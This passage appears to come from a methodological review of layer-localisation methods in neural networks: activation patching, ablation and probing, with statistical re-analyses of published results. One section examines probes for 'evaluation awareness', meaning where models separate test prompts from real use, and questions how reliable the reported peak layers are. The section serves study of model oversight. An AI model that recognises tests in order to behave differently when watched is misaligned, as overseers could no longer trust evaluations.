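The layer at which patching peaks depends most on the token position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored the clean state at one layer and token at a time. At the subject's last token, the best layer was 15, about a third of the way up, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points. At the last token of the prompt, the strongest effects were in the final layers.

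The design of a patching experiment can also force a peak at the last layer. Only the last position feeds the prediction of the next token, so patching that position after the last layer always restores a one-token answer completely. Jiang used this as a check on a 24-layer Mamba network. Patching the last layer recovered exactly 1.000 of the gap, and patching the layer before it recovered 0.975 and 0.984 on two tasks. Hossain and colleagues also patched the last prompt token, so their late peaks in Mistral and Llama are partly to be expected from the method.

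The reverse happens at the positions where the two prompts differ. If they differ in one token, patching it before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the profile starts at 1. For profiles that start high and decline, Niu and colleagues report a half-life, the relative depth at which the average effect has fallen to half its starting value. In Qwen2.5-VL, the half-life was about 0.6 for the height of a bar in a chart and 0.82 for the scale of the axis. In InternVL3.5, the order was reversed and the gap was small (0.69 and 0.66), so they don't claim that models generally measure the bar before applying the scale.

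Checking results against values that the design guarantees can also reveal errors. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to 300 questions. Probes that told the two versions apart peaked at relative depths of 0.21 to 0.52 in six models. Marín then patched states from the correct version into the incorrect one. No layer gave consistent recovery in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2, recovery was about 1 or higher at every layer, and Marín excludes this result, attributing it to a coding error. But if the two versions differ only in the added token, patching that position makes the rest of the computation identical to the correct run. Recovery should then be exactly 1 at every layer, and the excluded model comes closest to this. The missing peak in the other two models is therefore hard to interpret and is weak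 evidence that probing and patching disagree.

The size of a patching peak can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of facts, patching MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in training. In a task where the model has to repeat one of two names, the attention heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping the names preserved the normal pattern, with the names' roles exchanged.

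Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping but don't dismiss the results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can hide that the subject is a landmark, whereas a swap hides only which landmark it is.

The peak layer can depend on how the output is scored. Suppose a corrupted prompt gives "Paris" a logit of 1 and "Rome" a logit of 3, and all other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a logit of 6. A patch at layer A raises both logits by 2, while a patch at layer B raises Paris by 1 and lowers Rome by 1. Layer A increases the probability of Paris from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent and layer B only to 1.8 per cent, so A is the peak by probability. But A leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged and B increases it by 2, so B is the peak by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference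 because it leaves out components that raise every plausible answer. The choice of score also changed the relative importance of tokens in GPT-2 XL, where the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens by probability but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

**One layer or a window.** A single MLP often has a small effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that, for windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the peak from summing their separate effects. The single-layer profile had only a weak peak, at layer 15. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, so the joint peak measures the effect of the whole window, not of any single layer in it.

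*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that peak locations are also biased when windows are cut off at the first or last layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a ten-layer window labelled "layer 5" restores layers 1 to 10, but the one labelled "layer 1" restores only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 has an advantage over layers 1 to 4 simply because its window restores more layers. With smaller windows, clusters of peaks moved from layer 5 to layer 1 and from layer 24 to layer 28.

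### Averaging ratios

The normalised patching effect divides the recovered score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With several prompts, researchers can average the ratios or divide the average recovery by the average gap. These can give different peaks if some gaps are small, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Gap | Recovered at layer 10 | Recovered at layer 20 | Ratio at layer 10 | Ratio at layer 20 |
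|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Average of the ratios | | | | **0.83** | 0.55 |
| Ratio of the averages | | | | 0.54 | **0.68** |

Patching has a larger effect at layer 20 than at layer 10 in prompts 1 and 2, but the average of the ratios peaks at layer 10 because of prompt 3. In prompt 3, the effects at the two layers differ by only half a logit, and dividing by that prompt's gap of 0.4 logits turns this into a difference of 1.25. Each recovered logit counts 15 times as much in prompt 3 as in prompt 1.

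The average of the ratios is a reasonable measure of the share of the gap a patch recovers on a typical prompt, but it should include only prompts with a minimum gap. Datta and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would exclude prompt 3. Researchers should set this threshold before looking at the profile and use the same prompts at every layer. The median ratio (0.50 at layer 10 and 0.70 at layer 20) is less sensitive to small gaps than the average.

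The ratio of the averages has the same denominator at every layer, so the denominator can't affect which layer ranks first. The peak is the layer with the highest average score after patching, and the split test for a confidence set applies directly to that score.

### Why error bands are not an interval for the peak

Niu and colleagues recently reported patching profiles with 95 per cent error bands, computed from 500 resamples of the questions. They swapped two entries in a chart's legend and patched different positions in each layer. Restoration at the legend was highest in the early layers. It became substantial in the middle layers at the words in the prompt that name the data series, and was most prominent in the later layers at the last token.

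The bands ignore the grouping of questions by chart, but this may not matter much here. For another result, the difference between patching the top of a bar and patching its unchanged body, Niu and colleagues got almost the same interval whether they resampled by question (0.430 to 0.478) or by chart (0.431 to 0.478).

Even correctly grouped bands wouldn't give an interval for the peak, because they are pointwise: each band has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true average at its own layer. Two bands can also overlap even when a paired comparison shows that one layer is clearly worse.

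Pointwise 95 per cent bands can also be too narrow for locating the peak. With 28 layers, at least one band will miss its true average in more than 5 per cent of experiments, and in 76 per cent if the errors are independent. Simultaneous bands are wide enough that all of them contain their true averages in 95 per cent of experiments. The researcher can then keep every layer whose upper limit reaches the highest lower limit. When all the bands contain their true averages, this set includes the true peak, because the peak's upper limit is at least its true average and no layer's lower limit is above that average. The set is valid but usually contains more layers than one based on paired differences.

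### What moves an ablation peak

Ablation requires choosing a value to replace the removed activation. Suppose a component outputs 6 for questions and 4 for statements, so the signal is the difference between them. Setting the output to zero removes the signal, but also the constant 5 that later layers always receive, so some of the damage is unrelated to that difference. Replacing the output with its average, 5, removes only the signal, although the component never outputs 5. Replacing it with its value on a random other prompt gives a realistic 4 or 6, but half the time this inserts the wrong signal instead of removing it. If the constant part is large in early layers and the signal is large in later ones, zeroing will give an earlier peak than averaging.

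Later layers can also compensate for a removed layer. If layers 8 and 14 can each supply the same fact, removing only one of them doesn't reduce performance, so the ablation profile is flat at both. Removing pairs of layers would reveal this, but a 32-layer network has 496 pairs to test.

The opposite problem is that removing a layer can damage the model in general. Song and colleagues found that removing the first layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B hurt both the lookup task and a test of common sense, where accuracy fell by up to 0.3. An early peak shared by such different tasks may only mean that the rest of the network can't work without its first layers.

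Which layers matter most in ablation also depends on how answers are scored. Song and colleagues removed layers from the same models and scored them on the same multiple-choice exam in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, the damage was concentrated in the earliest layers. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and later layers also caused substantial losses. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate in a long answer. If removing a layer adds a 1 per cent risk at each token of an error that ruins the answer, only 37 per cent of 100-token answers would avoid such an error.

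To separate specific from general damage, a researcher can measure the loss on an unrelated task at every layer. In this invented example, each loss is a percentage of the accuracy above chance, which makes the two tasks comparable:

| Layer removed | Loss on the task | Loss on an unrelated task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **62** | 60 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 14 | 30 | 4 | **26** |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

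The peak moves from layer 1 to layer 14. Layer 1 could still do something specific to the task, but removing it damages the model too much for us to tell. As with selectivity, the peak of the difference needs its own confidence set.

When the ablation removes a direction instead of a whole layer, the natural baseline is to remove a random direction at the same layer, or several if the ablation removes several. Jiang's results show why every layer needs this baseline. On parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s so far is odd, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random one at 22 of 24 layers in a Mamba network and at 10 of 12 in a Pythia network. Many random directions carry little of the variation in the activations, so removing the probe's direction can do more damage simply because it carries more. In smaller networks, Jiang therefore also removed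 random directions with about the same variance as the probe's, and this did almost no damage either.

### Jiang's layer sweeps

Jiang compared probe and ablation peaks in three pretrained models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Mamba-130M. The tasks were parity, tracking the order of three objects as they change places, and the nesting depth of brackets (Dyck). Jiang fine-tuned each model with four random seeds, trained a probe at every layer and removed the probe's direction from the residual stream at that layer. The table gives the average loss of accuracy and its standard deviation over the seeds, again as a percentage of the accuracy above chance. Layers are numbered from 0.

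| Model | Task | Probe peak | Loss there | Ablation peak | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers | Dyck | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 | 11 | 3.6 ± 6.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Three objects | 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 | 11 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-410M, 24 layers | Dyck | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M, 24 layers | Dyck | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
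| Mamba-130M | Parity | 23 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | None clear | |
| Mamba-130M | Three objects | 23 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | None clear | |

Jiang concludes that, in every pretrained model, the layer with the best probe is different from the layer where ablation does the most damage. This holds for the averages on Dyck. On the other two tasks, both peaks in Pythia-160M are at layer 11, although the losses from ablation there are small.

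The Dyck losses vary a great deal between seeds. For Pythia-160M at layer 7, the 95 per cent t interval for the average loss is

$$30.2 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{19.0}{\sqrt{4}} = 30.2 \pm 30.2$$

or about 0 to 60 points. The factor is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because four seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval is 15 to 78 points for Mamba at layer 19, and −15 to 58 for Pythia-410M at layer 9. Losses can't be normally distributed so close to zero, so these limits are approximate.

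Whether the two peaks differ depends on the gap between the losses. Both losses come from the same four seeds, so the gap's standard error depends on how strongly they correlate. Jiang doesn't report the correlation, but we can bound the standard error from the extreme values the correlation could take. In Pythia-160M, the gap between layers 7 and 11 is 11.6 points, which is at most 1.5 standard errors, below the 3.18 needed for significance. In Pythia-410M, the gap is at most 1.9 standard errors. Only Mamba's gap is significant, at 45.6 points and at least 4.4 standard errors. Even this test is lenient, because Jiang used the same seeds to identify layer 19 as the highest of 24 layers. A Bonferroni correction for the 23 other layers would raise the threshold to about 10.

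The probe peaks are uncertain too. Pythia-160M's probes are close to their ceiling from layer 6 onwards. Jiang's rule, which takes the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum, gives a Dyck probe layer between 6 and 10, depending on the seed. That range includes the ablation peak at layer 7. In Mamba, the rule gives layers 20 to 23, all later than layer 19, so the peaks still disagree, but possibly by only one layer.

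A seed-by-seed comparison would help, but Jiang publishes only averages, not the peak of each seed. Counting how often the ablation peak comes before the probe peak would not be a fair test, because in Pythia-160M and Mamba the probe peaks at the last layer, so noise in the ablation peak can only move it earlier. A better test would be to choose a comparison layer using separate seeds, then check in each new seed whether removing the direction does more damage at that layer than at the probe's peak. If removal did more damage there in all four seeds, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.06, so at least five seeds are needed to reach 5 per cent.

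### The refit test

Jiang also questions whether removing a probe's direction removes the property at all. The check takes three steps:

1. Train a probe and take the direction $w$ that it reads, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every state: $h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on the changed states $h'$.

If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the state still encodes the property. Jiang ran this test on 60 small four-layer networks, and in 58 of them the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. To see why, suppose a state stores the same answer twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the first probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe reads the second. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and is unaffected if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model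 needs $y$.

A stronger test repeats the three steps until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached, then removes all the collected directions from the running model. In the small networks, removing one direction reduced above-chance accuracy on parity and the three-object task by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent. The losses from removing one direction were therefore small because the removal was incomplete.

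The stronger test also has weaknesses. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 removed directions, and even at chance a nonlinear trace of the property can survive. In one small Mamba network, the removal succeeded after 23 directions, but the model still solved parity well.

Jiang applied the full removal at only one layer per network, so there is no layer profile for it. The ablation peaks in the table show where the model is most sensitive to losing one direction. That may not be where it relies on the property most, since a layer that stores several copies of the property could score low just because removing one leaves the others.

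### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues reasoned that if patching locates where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. They designed ROME on this basis, to rewrite a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they measured the patching effect at every layer, then edited the fact at each of nine layers and scored how far the model moved towards the new answer.

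At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, patching effect and editing success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Locating facts by zeroing activations gave much the same result, as did looking only at the 74 facts whose patching effects were concentrated in a few layers.

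ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for patching to explain. But patching also explained little on a harder score, which measures whether the edit carries over to paraphrases of the prompt. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation in that score, and the patching effect added just 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble patching as closely as possible, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the target, and even there the patching effect added at most 3.2 points.

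They explain the result by proposing that many layers could store a fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, so the result doesn't refute their account of how models recall facts. But it undermines using patching to choose which layer to edit.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar split when they steered models away from outdated answers. They built one steering vector at the patching peak and applied it at different layers. Steering at an early layer where patching had almost no effect corrected at least as many answers as steering at the peak in all four models, and significantly more in Mistral (45 against 32 per cent). But steering at the peak changed fewer answers that were already right.

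### What agreement and disagreement support

When two measures peak at different layers, researchers can't substitute one for the other. As the question example shows, both measurements can still be correct, and the model may still use the information that the probe detects. If task A peaks at layer 12 by probing and task B at layer 19 by patching, the gap could come entirely from the methods. A comparison between tasks therefore needs the same measure for both and, for patching, the same kind of position, corruption and score.

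Agreement is more informative for some pairs of measures than for others. A probe and a patch on the residual stream both use the accumulated state, so they can agree on a layer that contributed nothing to the task. The patch also transplants the whole state, and the part that changes the answer may not be the property the probe decodes. Agreement is better evidence when a layer's update makes the property much easier to decode and removing that update damages this task more than others, because both results then concern what the layer itself adds.

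A more direct approach is to test whether one place depends on another. Niu and colleagues first restored the clean legend at an early layer, which recovered 0.97 of Qwen2.5-VL's preference for the right answer. When they then reset the words naming the data series to their corrupted state at a deeper layer, recovery fell to 0.54. Resetting other positions lowered recovery by at most 0.04. In InternVL3.5, resetting the same words lowered recovery from 0.91 to 0.70. Much of the legend's effect therefore passes through those words, which neither profile could have shown on its own.

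## How have published claims about peak depth held up?

The best-known claim about depth in language models is that BERT processes a sentence in a rough sequence, with grammar in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. Later work reproduced the measurements behind this claim but found that they don't support such a clear sequence. Two more recent claims, one about evaluation awareness and one about boundaries between stages of processing, depend on layer locations that are even less certain.

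### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT on eight tasks. In the 24-layer version, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these steps in the same order, the pipeline of the title. The 12-layer version gave much the same order.

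The study didn't compare peak layers. One of its measures was the centre of gravity of the weights that a probe learned when it could read all the layers at once. For the other, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each of which could read one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score $\Delta(\ell)$ from adding layer $\ell$. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

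$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_\ell \Delta(\ell)}$$

Two tasks can have very different expected layers even if both gain most at the same layer. Suppose 60 per cent of task A's gain comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over layers 2 to 24, which average 13. Its expected layer is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 13 = 5.8$. If task B gets only 30 per cent of its gain at layer 1, with the rest spread the same way, its expected layer is 9.4. B seems to come later only because its gains are more spread out.

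Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that the largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. They also used correlations to test the order of the tasks, which the original study had judged by eye. The expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity did not (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). The concentration of a task's gains correlated with that order almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.87), and the later tasks' gains were spread most evenly across layers.

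Tenney and colleagues had themselves reported that information for semantic tasks was spread across nearly the whole network. Niu and colleagues conclude that the case for a pipeline is "at best, inconclusive", because the data fit equally well with a network that handles grammar and meaning in parallel at all depths. They also object that layer numbers only give an order, so averaging them is a fallacy. That seems too strong, since each layer is one step of the computation and an average number of steps makes sense, but we can't tell from the average which steps matter.

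They also re-examined *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), which did use peak layers. In 12-layer BERT, the two surface tasks (such as guessing the length of a sentence) peaked at layers 3 and 4, the three syntactic tasks at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. If the type of task made no difference, the two surface tasks would have the earliest peaks of the ten only one time in 45, so there is some evidence that surface tasks peak first. There is little evidence that syntactic tasks peak before semantic ones. For the tense task, accuracy varied by at most 0.3 points across layers 6 to 11, so its peak could easily have been at a different layer.

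### The effect of sentence length on the order

The order also depends on which examples are in the test set. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results in 12-layer BERT and then sorted the examples by context length, the number of tokens that the model has to take into account. Longer examples tended to have later expected layers in several tasks. This can reverse a comparison, as in the following invented example:

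| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 3 | 7 | 80% | 6.2 |
| Names | 4 | 8 | 20% | 4.8 |

Grammatical links come a layer earlier than names at both lengths, but later overall because most of the links are long. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same reversal in BERT. Grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names in every range of lengths, but links of nine or more tokens had a higher expected layer than names of three to five tokens.

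Varying the mix of lengths separately for each task could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks, only 4 per cent of the 5,040 possible. Length therefore doesn't make the order arbitrary, and some pairs of tasks stayed in the same order under every mix. But a published order doesn't show how large the gaps between tasks are, and many were small to begin with. Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths reduced one gap by 86 per cent, or 0.73 layers, so the original gap was about 0.85 layers. Another gap became more than 50 times as large after a change of 1.24 layers, so it started at about 0.025 layers.

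Evidence from other models is mixed. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) probed two relatives of BERT and found that ELECTRA tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers, while XLNet behaves differently. Li and Subramani still describe the progression from surface features to syntax to semantics as established for early transformers. Their probes cover only a word's base form and inflection, so they don't test whether the progression holds in newer models.

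### Evaluation awareness in larger models

Manek measured where 11 models best separate test prompts from real use, and concluded that the peak moves from late to early layers as models grow:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Relative depth of the peak | AUROC at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.960 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.970 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.560 | 0.690 |
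| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.430 | 0.694 |

Peak depth in Qwen falls from 0.97 to 0.03 as the models get larger, but the smallest model doesn't fit the trend. Across all six models, the rank correlation between size and depth is −0.54. Chance alone would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 30 per cent of the time. So the trend would be weak evidence even if every depth in the table were exact. Gemma adds only three models, and the middle-sized one has the deepest peak.

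Manek acknowledges that the shift in Qwen happens somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where there are no models to test, and that all the scores come from one set of 400 prompts. Manek also warns that a late peak needn't mean late processing, which only an intervention such as patching or ablation could establish.

The two earliest peaks have a further problem. The direction at each layer is the difference between the average states at right and wrong answer letters, which follow questions about whether a prompt is a test. The method scores a new prompt by how far its tokens point in that direction on average. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the peak is in the state before the first layer, where the state at the answer letter depends only on the letter because attention hasn't yet brought in any of the question. The direction there can therefore reflect only the difference between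 the vectors for A and B, not anything about testing.

It still reaches an AUROC of 0.754, probably by picking up the multiple-choice wording of the test prompts. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, so they can use it earlier. That explanation can't apply to a peak before the first layer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the peak comes after only one layer.

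Noël resampled the 400 prompts to test how well these peaks can be located. The peak moved across 26 per cent of the network in the median case (about seven layers in a 28-layer model) and 83 per cent in the worst. Depending on the model, the number of different layers that ranked first ranged from one, meaning the peak didn't move, to eleven. Noël attributes the movement to the nearly flat top of the profiles and judges the peak layer "not identified".

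The data can't determine whether the depth changes with size, so the verdict doesn't mean that Manek was wrong. Showing that the depth stays the same would require narrow confidence sets at similar depths across sizes. Noël says that the depth "may well shift with scale".

The spread doesn't rule out a difference between particular models, though. The peaks of the 3- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models are 94 per cent of the network's depth apart, which is further than any peak moved under resampling. If both peaks are stable, chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. A confidence set for each model's peak would show whether they differ, at least for these prompts and this way of building the direction.

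### What the score at the peak measures

Noël also asked how high a direction would score if it contained no information about evaluation. The procedure keeps the pairs of answers that define the direction, but tosses a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as "test":

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the states at the two answers to question $i$. The coin tosses remove any consistent link with evaluation. Each random direction is scored the same way as a real one, by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Because the score takes the largest value across many layers and counts separation in either direction, a meaningless direction will nearly always score above zero.

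Noël did this for four Qwen 2.5 models, using both prompt formats in Manek's released code. On average, the random directions reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the random directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the random average with one format, but only 0.2 standard deviations above it with the other. The published scores for three of the models exceeded the random average by two standard deviations with only one format, and the fourth model's score did so with neither. The code doesn't record which format produced the published scores.

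This result means that a change in the peak's depth could have nothing to do with evaluation awareness. It isn't evidence that the models can't recognise tests, because even a direction that detects tests may not score much higher on prompts that differ so much in wording.

### Boundaries between processing stages

Some researchers look for the layers where processing changes, which may not be where any score is highest. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.60 up to layer 9, jumps to 0.85 at layer 10, and then rises slowly to a peak of 0.88 at layer 25. The change is between layers 9 and 10, even though the peak is at layer 25.

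Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, report two such boundaries in each of eight models. They combined three measures of change between neighbouring layers: how much the geometry of the states changes, how much the accuracy of linguistic probes changes, and how much the attention patterns change. The two highest peaks in the combined curve gave the boundaries, and 1,000 bootstrap resamples gave 95 per cent intervals:

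| Model | Layers | First boundary | Interval | Second boundary | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 2–24 | 23 | 8–30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 3–29 | 28 | 11–37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 2–24 | 26 | 9–30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 | 3–62 | 55 | 16–76 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 | 3–23 | 12 | 9–30 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 | 2–2 | 9 | 6–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 2–21 | 24 | 9–26 |
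| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 | 3–36 | 28 | 12–45 |

Only Qwen1.5-14B has narrow intervals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide ones to "physically diffuse" transitions, in which processing changes gradually over many layers, rather than to a failure of the method. A gradual change would produce wide intervals, but so would a procedure that kept jumping between separate peaks of similar height, or a curve with no real boundary.

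The bootstrap gives almost no information about where these boundaries are, because its intervals are almost as wide as the ranges produced by placing two boundaries at random. In a 32-layer network, with the boundaries at least three layers apart and not at either end, random placement gives 95 per cent ranges of layers 1 to 24 for the lower boundary and 7 to 30 for the upper one. The bootstrap intervals for Llama-2-7B are 2 to 24 and 8 to 30. In an 80-layer network, random placement gives 1 to 64 and 15 to 78, and the bootstrap intervals for Llama-3-70B are 3 to 62 and 16 to 76.

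The estimates look less random than their intervals suggest. All four Llama models have their first boundary between 31 and 41 per cent of depth, and all four Qwen models have theirs between 5 and 25 per cent. Boundaries placed at random would put four models within a range as narrow as Llama's only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The estimates probably wouldn't agree so well if each were as uncertain as its interval suggests, especially since every curve averages over 3,631 paragraphs. The bootstrap itself may be at fault. Two of the estimates lie outside their own intervals. One is layer 2 in Qwen1.5-7B, where the interval starts at 3, and the other is layer 9 in Qwen1.5-14B, where it ends at 8. So even the model with the narrow intervals has a second boundary that the resampling didn't reproduce.

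The boundary locations also depend on the measure. Estimates from the three separate measures differ by an average of 6 layers for the first boundary and 16 for the second. In Llama-3-70B, the estimates for the second boundary are layers 77, 55 and 28, so the published answer of 55 depends on how the researchers combined the measures.

Zhang and colleagues tried to confirm the boundaries by adding noise to each segment of the network and comparing the damage with that from adding noise to randomly placed segments. They used only 20 random placements, found no significant difference in any model, and say the test was too small to confirm that the boundaries matter. For now, the difference between the two families is better supported than any single boundary, although it rests on eight models, and those within each family share much of their design.

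### A difference that appeared in seven networks

Better evidence for a difference in depth comes from the comparison of usual and less usual parts of speech by Kunz and Kuhlmann. The table gives the peak layers behind their averages, first for an ordinary probe and then for one that also sees the plain word vector:

| Language of the model | Usual tag | Other tags | Usual tag, with word vector | Other tags, with word vector |
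|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| German | 6 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| English | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Finnish | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Swedish | 3 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Turkish | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

With the ordinary probe, the less usual tags peak later in all seven models, by an average of 2.6 layers (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 3.7). If neither kind of tag tended to peak later, the less usual tags would peak later in all seven models only once in 128 times.

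This result is convincing partly because the two tasks use the same labels, sentences and type of probe, which leaves few other differences that could move the peak. Kunz and Kuhlmann also stated in advance which task they expected to come later. They repeated the comparison in seven separately trained networks, so the interval covers variation between networks as well as between test items. However, less usual tags are rarer, which makes their scores noisier, and this noise may have pulled their average peak (6.1) towards the middle of the network (6.5).

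But the gap probably has more to do with word identity than with the order in which BERT processes grammar. A word's identity predicts its usual tag and is easiest to decode in the early layers. When the probe is also given the word vector, the less usual tags peak later in only three of the seven models and earlier in the other four.

### Whole profiles in protein models

Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, compared whole profiles, not just peaks. Protein language models process chains of amino acids much as other language models process text, and most learn by filling in missing amino acids or predicting the next one. The study probed 13 of these models on 15 tasks. Accuracy at labelling individual amino acids rose through almost all the layers. For properties of a whole protein, such as its stability, accuracy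 usually peaked earlier and then fell. Linear probes and probes that compare each protein with its ten nearest neighbours gave similar curves, and their best layers differed by a median of two.

Joeres and colleagues suggest that the late layers specialise in the model's training objective, which concerns single amino acids. They tested this by training one model further on six of the tasks. Its profiles for those tasks then generally rose through to the last layer, while its late layers became worse at predicting amino acids. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two observed peaks, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the profile changed as they had predicted. The result also answers the objection that the whole-protein probes might have produced an early peak by averaging over all positions, since the profiles changed while the averaging stayed the same.

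Pairs of tasks on the same data often had very similar curves across layers. Within each model, the curves for sorting proteins into two classes by location and into ten had an average correlation of 0.98. For two versions of a protein structure task, the average was 0.996. The agreement was weaker for fluorescence, at 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.24 between models. Highly correlated curves can still peak several layers apart if both have flat tops. The study reports that the best layer was the same in three random subsamples of the data, which is encouraging, but three repeats are too few to give an interval.

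The contrast between the two kinds of task is also based on only three tasks about single amino acids, two of which are versions of the same task. Within those limits, the results don't support a general progression from simple properties in early layers to complex ones in late layers. Easier and harder versions of a task mostly had similar profiles, and the best layer depended more on how closely the task resembled what the model had learned to predict.
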